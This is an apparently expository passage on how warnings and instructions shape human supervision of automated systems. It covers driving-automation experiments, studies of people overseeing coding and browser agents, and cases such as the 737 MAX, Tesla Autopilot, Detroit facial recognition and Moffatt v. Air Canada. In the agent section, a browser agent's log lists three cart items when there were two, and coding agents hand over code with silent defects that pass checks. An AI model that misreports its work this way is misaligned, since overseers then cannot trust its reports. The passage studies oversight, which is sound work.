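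| Task | Basic information | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving to Level 2 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Manual driving to Level 3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Both the manual and the tutorial made it easier for drivers to turn on Level 2. They also taught drivers some of the rules, such as that Level 3 was available only below a certain speed. But neither helped with the change from Level 3 to Level 2, after which the driver has to watch the road again. The confidence intervals are wide, so the differences between the two kinds of instruction deserve little weight.

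The two experiments are compatible. A manual can teach someone which button to press and when a function is available, because these things are fixed. But judging whether a car can handle the next junction is a skill that people may need practice to learn.

### A tutor in the car

Boelhouwer and colleagues therefore tried teaching people while they drove. In the 2020 experiment, 19 people read a brochure for ten minutes before driving a simulated Level 2 car. Another 19 received the same information from a digital tutor, which spoke and projected pictures onto the windscreen. The tutor introduced each function on an empty road, let the driver try it and gave feedback afterwards. Before a difficult situation, it reminded the driver of the relevant limit, for example that the car could not function reliably in fog, but it never told anyone to take over.

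All 38 people drove two sessions, and 22 returned for a third two weeks later. The tutor was active only in the first session. The table shows how often drivers left the automation on when it was unsafe.

| Session | Brochure | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| First, with the tutor active | 27 of 95 (28%) | 13 of 95 (14%) |
| Second, ten minutes later | 16 of about 76 (21%) | 12 of about 76 (16%) |
| Third, two weeks later | 6 of 44 (14%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

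In the first session, drivers with the tutor also took over earlier. In the fog, they did so an average of 11.3 seconds before a possible collision, compared with 3.5 seconds for the brochure group. But the tutor's reminder arrived with the fog, which made it close to a warning, so this difference doesn't show how much drivers had learned. In the two later sessions, which are a better test of learning, the tutor group still made fewer unsafe decisions. The difference wasn't conclusive in either session alone, but an analysis of all three sessions together confirmed it.

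In the third session, however, the tutor's users took over unnecessarily in 15 of 44 safe situations, compared with 7 of 44 for the brochure group. Total errors were therefore about the same in both groups. Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest that repeated mention of limits made people more cautious in general, without making them better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones. For a car this may be an acceptable trade-off, because an unnecessary take-over usually reduces comfort only a little.

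One junction shows how a vague limit leads to such errors. The car could handle it, but in the second session 20 of the 38 drivers made the wrong decision. Several said the buildings were so close to the road that they might block the cameras. These drivers had understood the limit, but neither the brochure nor the tutor covered how far the cameras could see. An instruction such as "take over if you cannot see into the side road yourself" would have given them something to check, though the provider would first have to confirm that the car can handle any junction where the driver can see into the side road.

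A real tutor would be harder to build than this one, because the researchers knew what was coming in each scenario and triggered the feedback by hand. A car would have to detect the fog or the missing lane markings itself. Every group in the experiment also received some information. According to Boelhouwer and colleagues, many owners never read the manual, so ordinary drivers may do worse than the brochure group did.

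Other evidence suggests that people can learn to recognise a system's limits, but only where failures have a visible cause. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures of a car's automation. The drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner when a failure was predictable than when it was not. Because all 16 had the training, the study does not show how much of this difference the training caused. In a simulator study of 65 drivers, Feinauer found that adding game elements to instruction improved both their understanding and their reliance on the system.

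### Names and descriptions

Many drivers know less than the people in these experiments. Boelhouwer and colleagues cite research in which salespeople told at least a quarter of buyers nothing about driver assistance. For these buyers, the system's name may be the main explanation of its autonomy.

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed about 2,000 US drivers on the names of five Level 2 driving automation systems, without telling them which company made each. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so its reputation may explain part of the difference. A new name would not have that reputation, but it could still lead people to overestimate what the system can do.

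Singer and Jenness (2020) tested descriptions more directly. They introduced the same partially automated driving system to two groups, 90 people in total. One group heard about "AutonoDrive", with an emphasis on its abilities and convenience, and the other about "DriveAssist", with an emphasis on its limits and the driver's responsibility. People in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe that the system would handle situations beyond its abilities. Because the name and the emphasis changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects, but sales material usually combines them too.

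Both studies measured people's beliefs but not their driving. They support rules like California's against misleading names, because false beliefs about autonomy are worth preventing. But correcting those beliefs may not be enough to change how people drive.

### Knowing a rule and expecting to need it

The best evidence for this comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a test-track study in Sweden of how drivers respond when they suddenly have to intervene in a very reliable automated car. All six researchers worked for Volvo Cars. A hidden safety driver in the back seat helped simulate the automation, which followed another car for 30 minutes without a problem. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning.

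The drivers had good instructions. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), 16 of the 76 drivers who faced this situation had received written instructions and 60 had received detailed classroom training. Both groups learned that they had to supervise the car throughout, that they could steer or brake at any time, and that they would need to act if, for example, there was an object in the lane. They also received reminders during the drive if they looked away too often or for too long.

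Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to the crash rate. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had not realised they needed to do anything or had realised it too late.

These drivers had been taught that the car might not avoid an object in its lane, but they did not expect to need that rule at that moment. The car had handled everything for half an hour, so it was natural to assume it would handle this too. A person in that position can remember the instructions perfectly and still wait a second too long, and the object came fully into view only about three seconds before impact.

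The instructions may still have helped. 72% of drivers avoided the object, and because every driver received some instructions, the experiment can't show how many would have crashed without them. The explanation based on expectations also relies partly on what people said afterwards, and someone who has just hit a parked car may be more inclined to report having trusted the automation. But the drivers' behaviour supports their accounts. Those who crashed were slower at every stage of their response, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

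Victor and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should either design automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead. A longer manual would do neither, but practice might do more, because a driver who has once had to brake for an object the car ignored has reason to expect the car to ignore another.

### What makes a take-over request work

Alternatively, the car can tell the driver when to act. A take-over request has to allow time for several steps. According to Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, drivers must look back at the road, work out what is happening, decide what to do, and move their hands and feet to the controls before they can steer or brake.

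*"Take over!"* (Gold et al., 2013) compared takeover requests made five and seven seconds before a hazard. With five seconds' warning, drivers reacted faster but generally drove worse afterwards. Reaction time alone is therefore not enough to judge a request, because a hurried driver may change lanes without checking the mirror.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control after requests that were not urgent. The ten-second wait in the UN rule for Level 3 cars is therefore enough for many drivers but not all. The slowest drivers would probably have responded faster to an urgent request, so the upper figure overstates the time people need in an emergency. Their slow responses are still a good reason for the car to have a safe fallback.

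Urgency and clarity also matter. A driver looking at a phone can hear an alarm but can't see a message on the dashboard. But a driver who hears a louder alarm learns only that something is wrong. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues tested how displays affected the responses of 25 people in a simulator who had to either brake or change lanes. The displays ranged from one that added little information to one with an arrow showing the right manoeuvre. They did not significantly change how quickly people first reacted, but people made more correct decisions when the display showed which lanes were free or which manoeuvre to make.

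Stating the reason for a takeover request is less clearly useful. In another simulator experiment, drivers who saw the reason felt safer and liked the system better, but did not take over better. A driver with only a few seconds probably benefits more from "left lane blocked" than from "camera fault". The system can leave the reason until the car has stopped or the road is clear, when it may help the driver anticipate the next request.

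#### Requests and silent failures

The car on the Swedish track could not warn of an object it had not detected, just as the tractor cannot warn of a crouching picker it misclassifies as a bush. Better wording, more time or a louder sound would not have helped.

Takeover requests could even make such failures more dangerous, if drivers assume that the car will always warn them when it reaches a limit. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this over five simulated commutes of 25 minutes each. For 22 drivers, the Level 2 car handled everything. For another 23, it asked the driver to take over five times per drive, four seconds before reaching a limit such as a left turn or heavy rain. Near the end of the last drive, however, the car failed silently in both groups. It ignored a 10 km/h sign and kept going towards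 a construction barrier, while the display showed that the automation was active.

| In the silent failure | No earlier requests | Earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Acted only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 of 22 (86%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 of 22 (36%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had received requests trusted the car less and reacted significantly faster. The requests seem to have reminded them that the car had limits, rather than persuading them that it would announce every one. This is encouraging for honest communication about autonomy, but the researchers recruited the groups months apart and did not assign drivers randomly. In the group with requests, 35% drove every day, compared with 14% in the other group, which could explain some of the faster reactions. The group with requests had also practised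 taking over more than 20 times, so the benefit may have come from practice rather than from knowing that limits exist.

The requests didn't solve the problem either, as nearly two thirds of the drivers who had received them still passed the sign before acting. All 45 drivers also had a monitoring system that warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds, and before every drive the researchers reminded them of their duty to supervise.

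Supervision itself seems to slow people down. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) reports that, in a simulator, people supervising a Level 2 car responded to hazards significantly later than manual drivers, most of whom acted before a hazard developed. A supervisor first has to decide whether the car will act, which takes time that a manual driver would spend braking.

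### Supervising software agents

An agent that writes code can also fail with or without a signal. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of failure in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and produced a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the check.

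The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Developers of real agents give a similar warning. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or change the code themselves.

They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows where their checking went wrong.

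| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the right one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people therefore followed the usual advice to check the agent's work, but they failed because they did not know what to check. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a gym member's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but running the supplied example again would not.

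Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they give no detection rate to compare with the 39%. The comparison would also be unfair, because participants could hardly overlook a visible defect when the software would not let them hand in the code and continue until it passed a check.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The share of defects fixed did not rise with experience of using AI agents, which suggests that people don't learn to supervise agents well just by using them often.

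Feedback may help more. After the first three tasks, participants saw whether their solutions had really worked. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so an employer can't use a supervisor's confidence to decide which work needs rechecking.

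#### Showing what the agent did

A better record of the agent's work might guide people who don't know where to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Magentic-UI shows its plan, describes each action, keeps screenshots and asks for approval before doing anything irreversible.

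In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts that finished ended with a wrong answer. Approval requests could not have prevented these errors, because giving a wrong sum is not an irreversible action. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in an online shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

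The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting finished work. People found the most errors with a summary of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart draws attention to the agent's plan, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

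In the last study, which had 12 participants, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were also more confident in the answer than people using the old display, by about 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are imprecise because the study was so small, but they are still a warning to providers that a clearer display can make an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

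### What carries over from driving

The Swedish drivers knew that the car might not avoid an object, and the programmers knew that a passing check did not prove the code correct, but many in both groups acted as if the warning did not apply to the case in front of them. A provider of agents should therefore not assume that a general statement of limits will lead people to supervise well, even if they remember it when quizzed.

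A visible failure seems to restore attention in both settings, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this result is tentative. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found something similar with a simulated Level 3 car, where drivers' trust fell immediately after a failure and then fully recovered. The commuters who received several requests on every drive still reacted faster on their fifth drive, which suggests that the effect of repeated reminders lasts longer than that of a single failure.

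The findings on how many seconds a driver needs to take over apply much less to AI agents. A car at 70 km/h covers about 58 metres in three seconds and can't wait while its driver thinks, but an agent usually can wait. A provider can make it stop before it deletes a file or sends an invoice, and stay stopped until somebody has checked the action properly. The findings are therefore of little use for an agent that waits, though they matter for one that continues unless a person objects in time.

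Supervisors of agents also have disadvantages that drivers don't. A driver can see the road without the car's sensors, while an agent's supervisor often sees only the agent's report of its work. Almost every driver also knows how to brake for an obstacle, but many people ask agents for code that they couldn't write or judge. Instructions for an agent should point to independent evidence, such as the shopping cart instead of the agent's log, and identify tasks that need a reviewer with particular skills.

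Methods of monitoring the human don't transfer well either. Cars can check whether a driver is looking at the road. Safe supervision requires that, but the Swedish crashes show it isn't enough. For the programmers, eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good supervision from bad. Those who fixed a silent defect spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A company that counted clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

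Specific warnings are likely to help more than general ones here too. If the programmers had read "These tests do not cover refunds", they would have known what to try next. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should explain what a passing check establishes and highlight untested requirements, but they have not yet measured whether this works. Such warnings also require the provider, or the agent itself, to know what the tests leave out, and silent failures often come from cases that nobody thought of.

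## Accidents and court cases: what operators had been told

Accident reports and court files describe people who were doing their ordinary work or driving home, whereas participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching them. The reports and files also often show what the people involved had read beforehand.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a function missing from the manual

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. On both flights, a wrong sensor reading led the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, and followed a fixed rule that engineers had written. But its pilots, like many AI operators, had to supervise a system that nobody had described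 to them.

The engines of the 737 MAX were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

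Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing planned to downplay the function and rejected an indicator light for it. A prominent new function could have meant more training for pilots moving from older 737s, which gave Boeing a reason to downplay it. The manual did contain a procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", which included cutting power to the stabilizer's motor. This was the right response to the MCAS failure, but the manual didn't describe that failure.

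To the Lion Air crew, the failure looked like several problems at once. As the plane took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, the nose began to drop by itself. It later did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly countered the last few.

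A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements they noticed the pattern, and the captain cut the power to the motor. He switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. They had found the remedy by trial and error, which is hard for a crew to do soon after take-off.

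Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the manual. The new text gave pilots a proper intervention trigger. It described the signs of a false sensor reading, including repeated nose-down movements, and told them to cut the power and leave it off. Four months later the Ethiopian crew discussed the power switches and appear to have used them. But the stabilizer was already in a nose-down position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact they seem to have restored the power and briefly raised the nose. Five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again.

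The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined why Boeing and the FAA had expected pilots to cope. Its September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, lists what Boeing had assumed.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise an unintended stabilizer movement | It came with a shaking column and conflicting speed and altitude readings |
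| They would immediately correct the stabilizer's position | The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first movement |
| They would treat repeated movements as a runaway stabilizer and follow that procedure | Neither accident crew did so at the first movement |

Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator that moved the stabilizer but did not simulate the false sensor reading, so none of the other alarms went off. It then rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers take into account every alarm a failure can set off, and that aircraft show pilots which action comes first. The NTSB chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. A provider of X-ray software would repeat Boeing's mistake if it tested radiologists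 with one planted error on a quiet afternoon and assumed they would respond as well during a busy night shift.

Boeing worked on new procedures and training and also changed the design. According to Air101 (2019), the FAA's deputy administrator told Congress that MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the independent experts the agency appointed to evaluate the redesign.

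### Tesla's Autopilot: limits that drivers could read

Tesla described the limits of Autopilot, its Level 2 driving system, in the Model S owner's manual. The manual repeatedly warned drivers to pay attention and said that the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads. In May 2016, a Model S was driving on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, on a highway with crossing traffic, when a truck turned across its path. The car went under the trailer, and the car's driver died.

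Tesla had not designed the system to detect a truck crossing the road, so the car neither braked nor gave a warning. According to slides by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2018), the driver had about seven seconds to respond, but he did not brake or steer. Earlier in the trip, the car had given him six warnings that were both audible and visual, and a seventh that was only visual.

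The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's over-reliance on the automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design, which let the car driver ignore the road for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's own guidance ruled out. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that monitoring the driver's hands on the steering wheel was not an effective way to ensure attention. No safeguard kept drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, either. Software with a map can enforce a limit on road type, so there was little reason to leave that limit to the manual.

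NHTSA, which regulates road safety, was more lenient at first. Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer* quotes the agency's conclusion that Tesla's information on the system's limits was "perhaps not as specific as it could be". NHTSA found no pattern of defects and saw no need to investigate further.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers a March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which another Tesla using Autopilot hit a crash attenuator, a cushion at the end of a road barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash a year later in Delray Beach, Florida, in which a Tesla went under a truck's trailer. That crash was strikingly similar to the one in Williston, although by then the failure was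 public knowledge.

NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes (The Washington Times, 2024). IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* gives the main categories. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering function, and in 145 it left the road because of poor grip.

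NHTSA concluded in April 2024 that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for such a permissive feature. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do. In 2017 the agency had counted Tesla's warnings in the company's favour. It now described the misuse as foreseeable, which meant that preventing it was partly the manufacturer's responsibility.

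Tesla had already recalled the cars in December 2023, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy included more effective warnings. By July 2025 about 98.6% of the two million cars had received it, according to the NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers paid more attention, and NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

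#### The Benavides verdict

A civil jury in Miami considered a similar question about an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

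In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the verdict against the company was $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. In its pre-trial ruling, the court had considered the company's marketing as well as its warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the ruling mentioned a 2016 video with the statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". A driver who had seen this video and read the manual would have received contradictory instructions.

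Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not agreed to use Autopilot and had no reason to read about it, so a warning in the manual could protect them only if the driver obeyed it.

The verdict is not final. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page listed the case as pending in August 2026. The Chamber, a business lobby that supports Tesla in the appeal, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The jury's percentage doesn't show how much weight jurors gave to the marketing, the driver monitoring or the lack of road restrictions.

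### Facial recognition: a lead that police treated as proof

Police facial recognition software compares a photograph of a suspect with a database and returns people who look similar. In Detroit, the detective in Robert Williams's case had received a prominent warning that such a match was only an investigative lead and "NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION". The warning, which the ACLU of Maryland quotes from court exhibits, also said that further investigation was needed to establish any connection to the crime.

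Police arrested Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, but he was innocent. Their warrant was based on the match and on a witness who picked his photograph from a lineup. The ACLU of Maryland describes five other arrests that also involved both a false match and a person's false identification. In one of them, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant.

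A lineup can repeat the software's mistake while seeming to confirm its answer. A search for faces like the suspect's tends to find a lookalike, and a witness then tends to pick the lookalike from among less similar faces. The warning required further investigation but did not specify which kinds of evidence were independent of the match, so a detective could believe that a lineup met the requirement.

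Williams sued the city, alleging that the detective had left important facts out of the warrant request and that Detroit had neither a policy on facial recognition nor training in its dangers, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* page. The ACLU represented him and campaigns against police use of the technology, so its account is not neutral. No court ruled on his claims. Detroit settled in June 2024 without admitting liability and paid $300,000, as ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports.

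The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the police rules that Detroit agreed to enforce. The rules keep the old warning almost word for word and add procedures to accompany it.

| Weakness | New rule |
|---|---|
| A lineup could pass for confirmation | A match plus a lineup identification is not enough for an arrest, and officers need other reliable evidence |
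| The match could distort the lineup | A supervisor must first confirm independent evidence against the suspect, and the officer showing the photographs must not know who the suspect is |
| The warning did not explain when matches fail | The report on a match must list faults in the photograph, such as poor light, and explain that every match is false if the culprit is not in the database |
| A judge might not learn how weak the evidence was | Officers must attach that report to any request for a warrant against the person it names |
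| One detective could act on a match | Two examiners and a supervisor must approve the lead, and two commanding officers must approve an arrest |

Police may now use the software only for serious violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, which excludes thefts like the one in Williams's case. The penalty for breaking the rules is dismissal, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

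These instructions are much better than the original warning because a supervisor can check whether an officer has followed them. The remaining weakness is that the form on which officers record their other evidence has a box for "Witness Statements", which a hurried officer could tick based on the lineup alone. The commanding officers who approve the arrest would have to notice the mistake.

### Incident reports on medical devices

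Reports to regulators cover many more events than lawsuits do, though in less detail. US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that may involve their devices, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 on devices that use machine learning, 16% of which described actual harm. The analysis separated problems with the device from problems with how people used it.

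| Type of problem | Reports | Reports that described harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

Reported problems of use were about four times as likely to involve harm as reported device problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). This ratio doesn't measure how dangerous each kind of problem is, because a malfunction can require a report even if nobody was hurt, while a user's harmless mistake may never be noticed. One mammography device also accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, many of them about mechanical faults that have little to do with AI.

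Five of the reports concern people who used a home heart monitor during a heart attack. The monitor displayed "normal sinus rhythm", which may have been correct, because the heart can keep a normal rhythm during a heart attack. At least one person delayed seeking help after seeing the result. The labelling stated that the device could not detect heart attacks, and the manufacturer attributed these events to user error. But someone with chest pain is unlikely to consult the labelling. The manufacturer could have put "This does not rule out a heart attack" next to the result.

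*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis, covered 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by their manufacturers. Of the 31 devices with reported problems of use, 12 had been recalled (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjustment for other characteristics, problems of use were associated with about 3.3 times the rate of recall, but the 95% interval ran from just under 1 to almost 11.

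Ren and colleagues write that deviations in use "most often triggered recalls", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They recorded whether anyone had ever reported such a problem with a device, not why the manufacturer recalled it. Software problems were nearly as common, reported for 11 of the recalled devices. A widely used device may also attract more reports of every kind and be more likely to be recalled.

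The official categories add to the uncertainty. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions. Many of these came from user mistakes, such as inserting an expired test strip, so counts based on such labels would understate problems with how devices are used.

### Failures without a comparison group

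This evidence can't show how often instructions work, because investigators don't write a report when a driver reads the manual, watches the road and brakes for a crossing truck. NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes would be alarming if drivers had rarely faced such hazards, but less so if they had safely handled a million of them, and we can't tell which is true from the crash count alone. No one compared these drivers with a similar group who weren't given the manual to see whether that group crashed more.

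Cases also reach the public selectively. A wrongful arrest becomes known only if the suspect can establish his innocence and someone takes up his case. People are more likely to sue when the injury is severe and the defendant can pay, and many lawsuits end in settlements that leave the facts undecided. The FDA's database has a similar problem. The 489 reports that Lin and colleagues found there concerned only 36 of 691 devices. The other devices may have been safe, little used or badly monitored.

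The earlier Lion Air flight is an exception because it can be compared with the flight that crashed. The two crews had the same aircraft, fault and manual, but only the first landed. The aircraft's flight recorder held data from both flights, so investigators could examine both responses in the same detail. However, two crews are far too few to show why the outcomes differed.

Detroit's settlement could produce better evidence. It required the police to review every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a facial recognition lead preceded an arrest or warrant, and to check whether independent evidence supported the arrest or warrant. This would show how often officers had followed or ignored the old warning. Comparing those rates with the rates under the new rules would not be an experiment, but it would be much more informative than a list of known wrongful arrests.

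Single cases are better for testing a claim that something will always work. If one attentive crew misreads a failure, that refutes the assumption that pilots will recognise it immediately. The cases also reveal mechanisms, such as the lookalike in the lineup, that a provider can test on a larger scale.

### When instructions protect a provider

A Canadian dispute shows that correct information offers little protection if the same company also gives out wrong information. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but linked to a page that contradicted this. He bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within days, but Air Canada refused his application.

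In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what a chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for all the information on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

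The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used. The company relied on its contract terms but failed to submit them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have helped. Still, under the tribunal's reasoning, companies that plan to rely on a notice such as "the chatbot can make mistakes" may have to explain why a customer who has already asked the company should have to look up the answer again.

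The law differs between countries and products, and no court in these cases ruled on instructions under the EU AI Act. But the outcomes depend on similar facts. Instructions protect a provider best when they require a check that the user can make and would expect to make. If a radiologist skipped an unflagged X-ray, the maker of triage software could point to a clear instruction, a trained reader and an image that was still in her queue. Tesla's position was weaker because its system allowed the inattention that its manual prohibited, and its marketing suggested that the driver was hardly necessary.

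A deployer bears more responsibility when it knows a system's limits and controls how the output is used. The Detroit police had the warning, and only they could decide what evidence an arrest required. Air Canada chose to let a chatbot answer questions about refunds. It would have been unreasonable to blame the software's developer alone in either case, although a developer that had concealed a known fault would have shared the blame.

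An operator who ignores a rule he could easily have followed also bears responsibility, and the Miami jury assigned McGee the larger share. Blaming an operator who lacked the time, training or authority to follow the rule is harder to justify. A hospital that forwards the provider's warning to its radiologists and then schedules 15 seconds per X-ray is still responsible, because it decides whether they can follow the warning.
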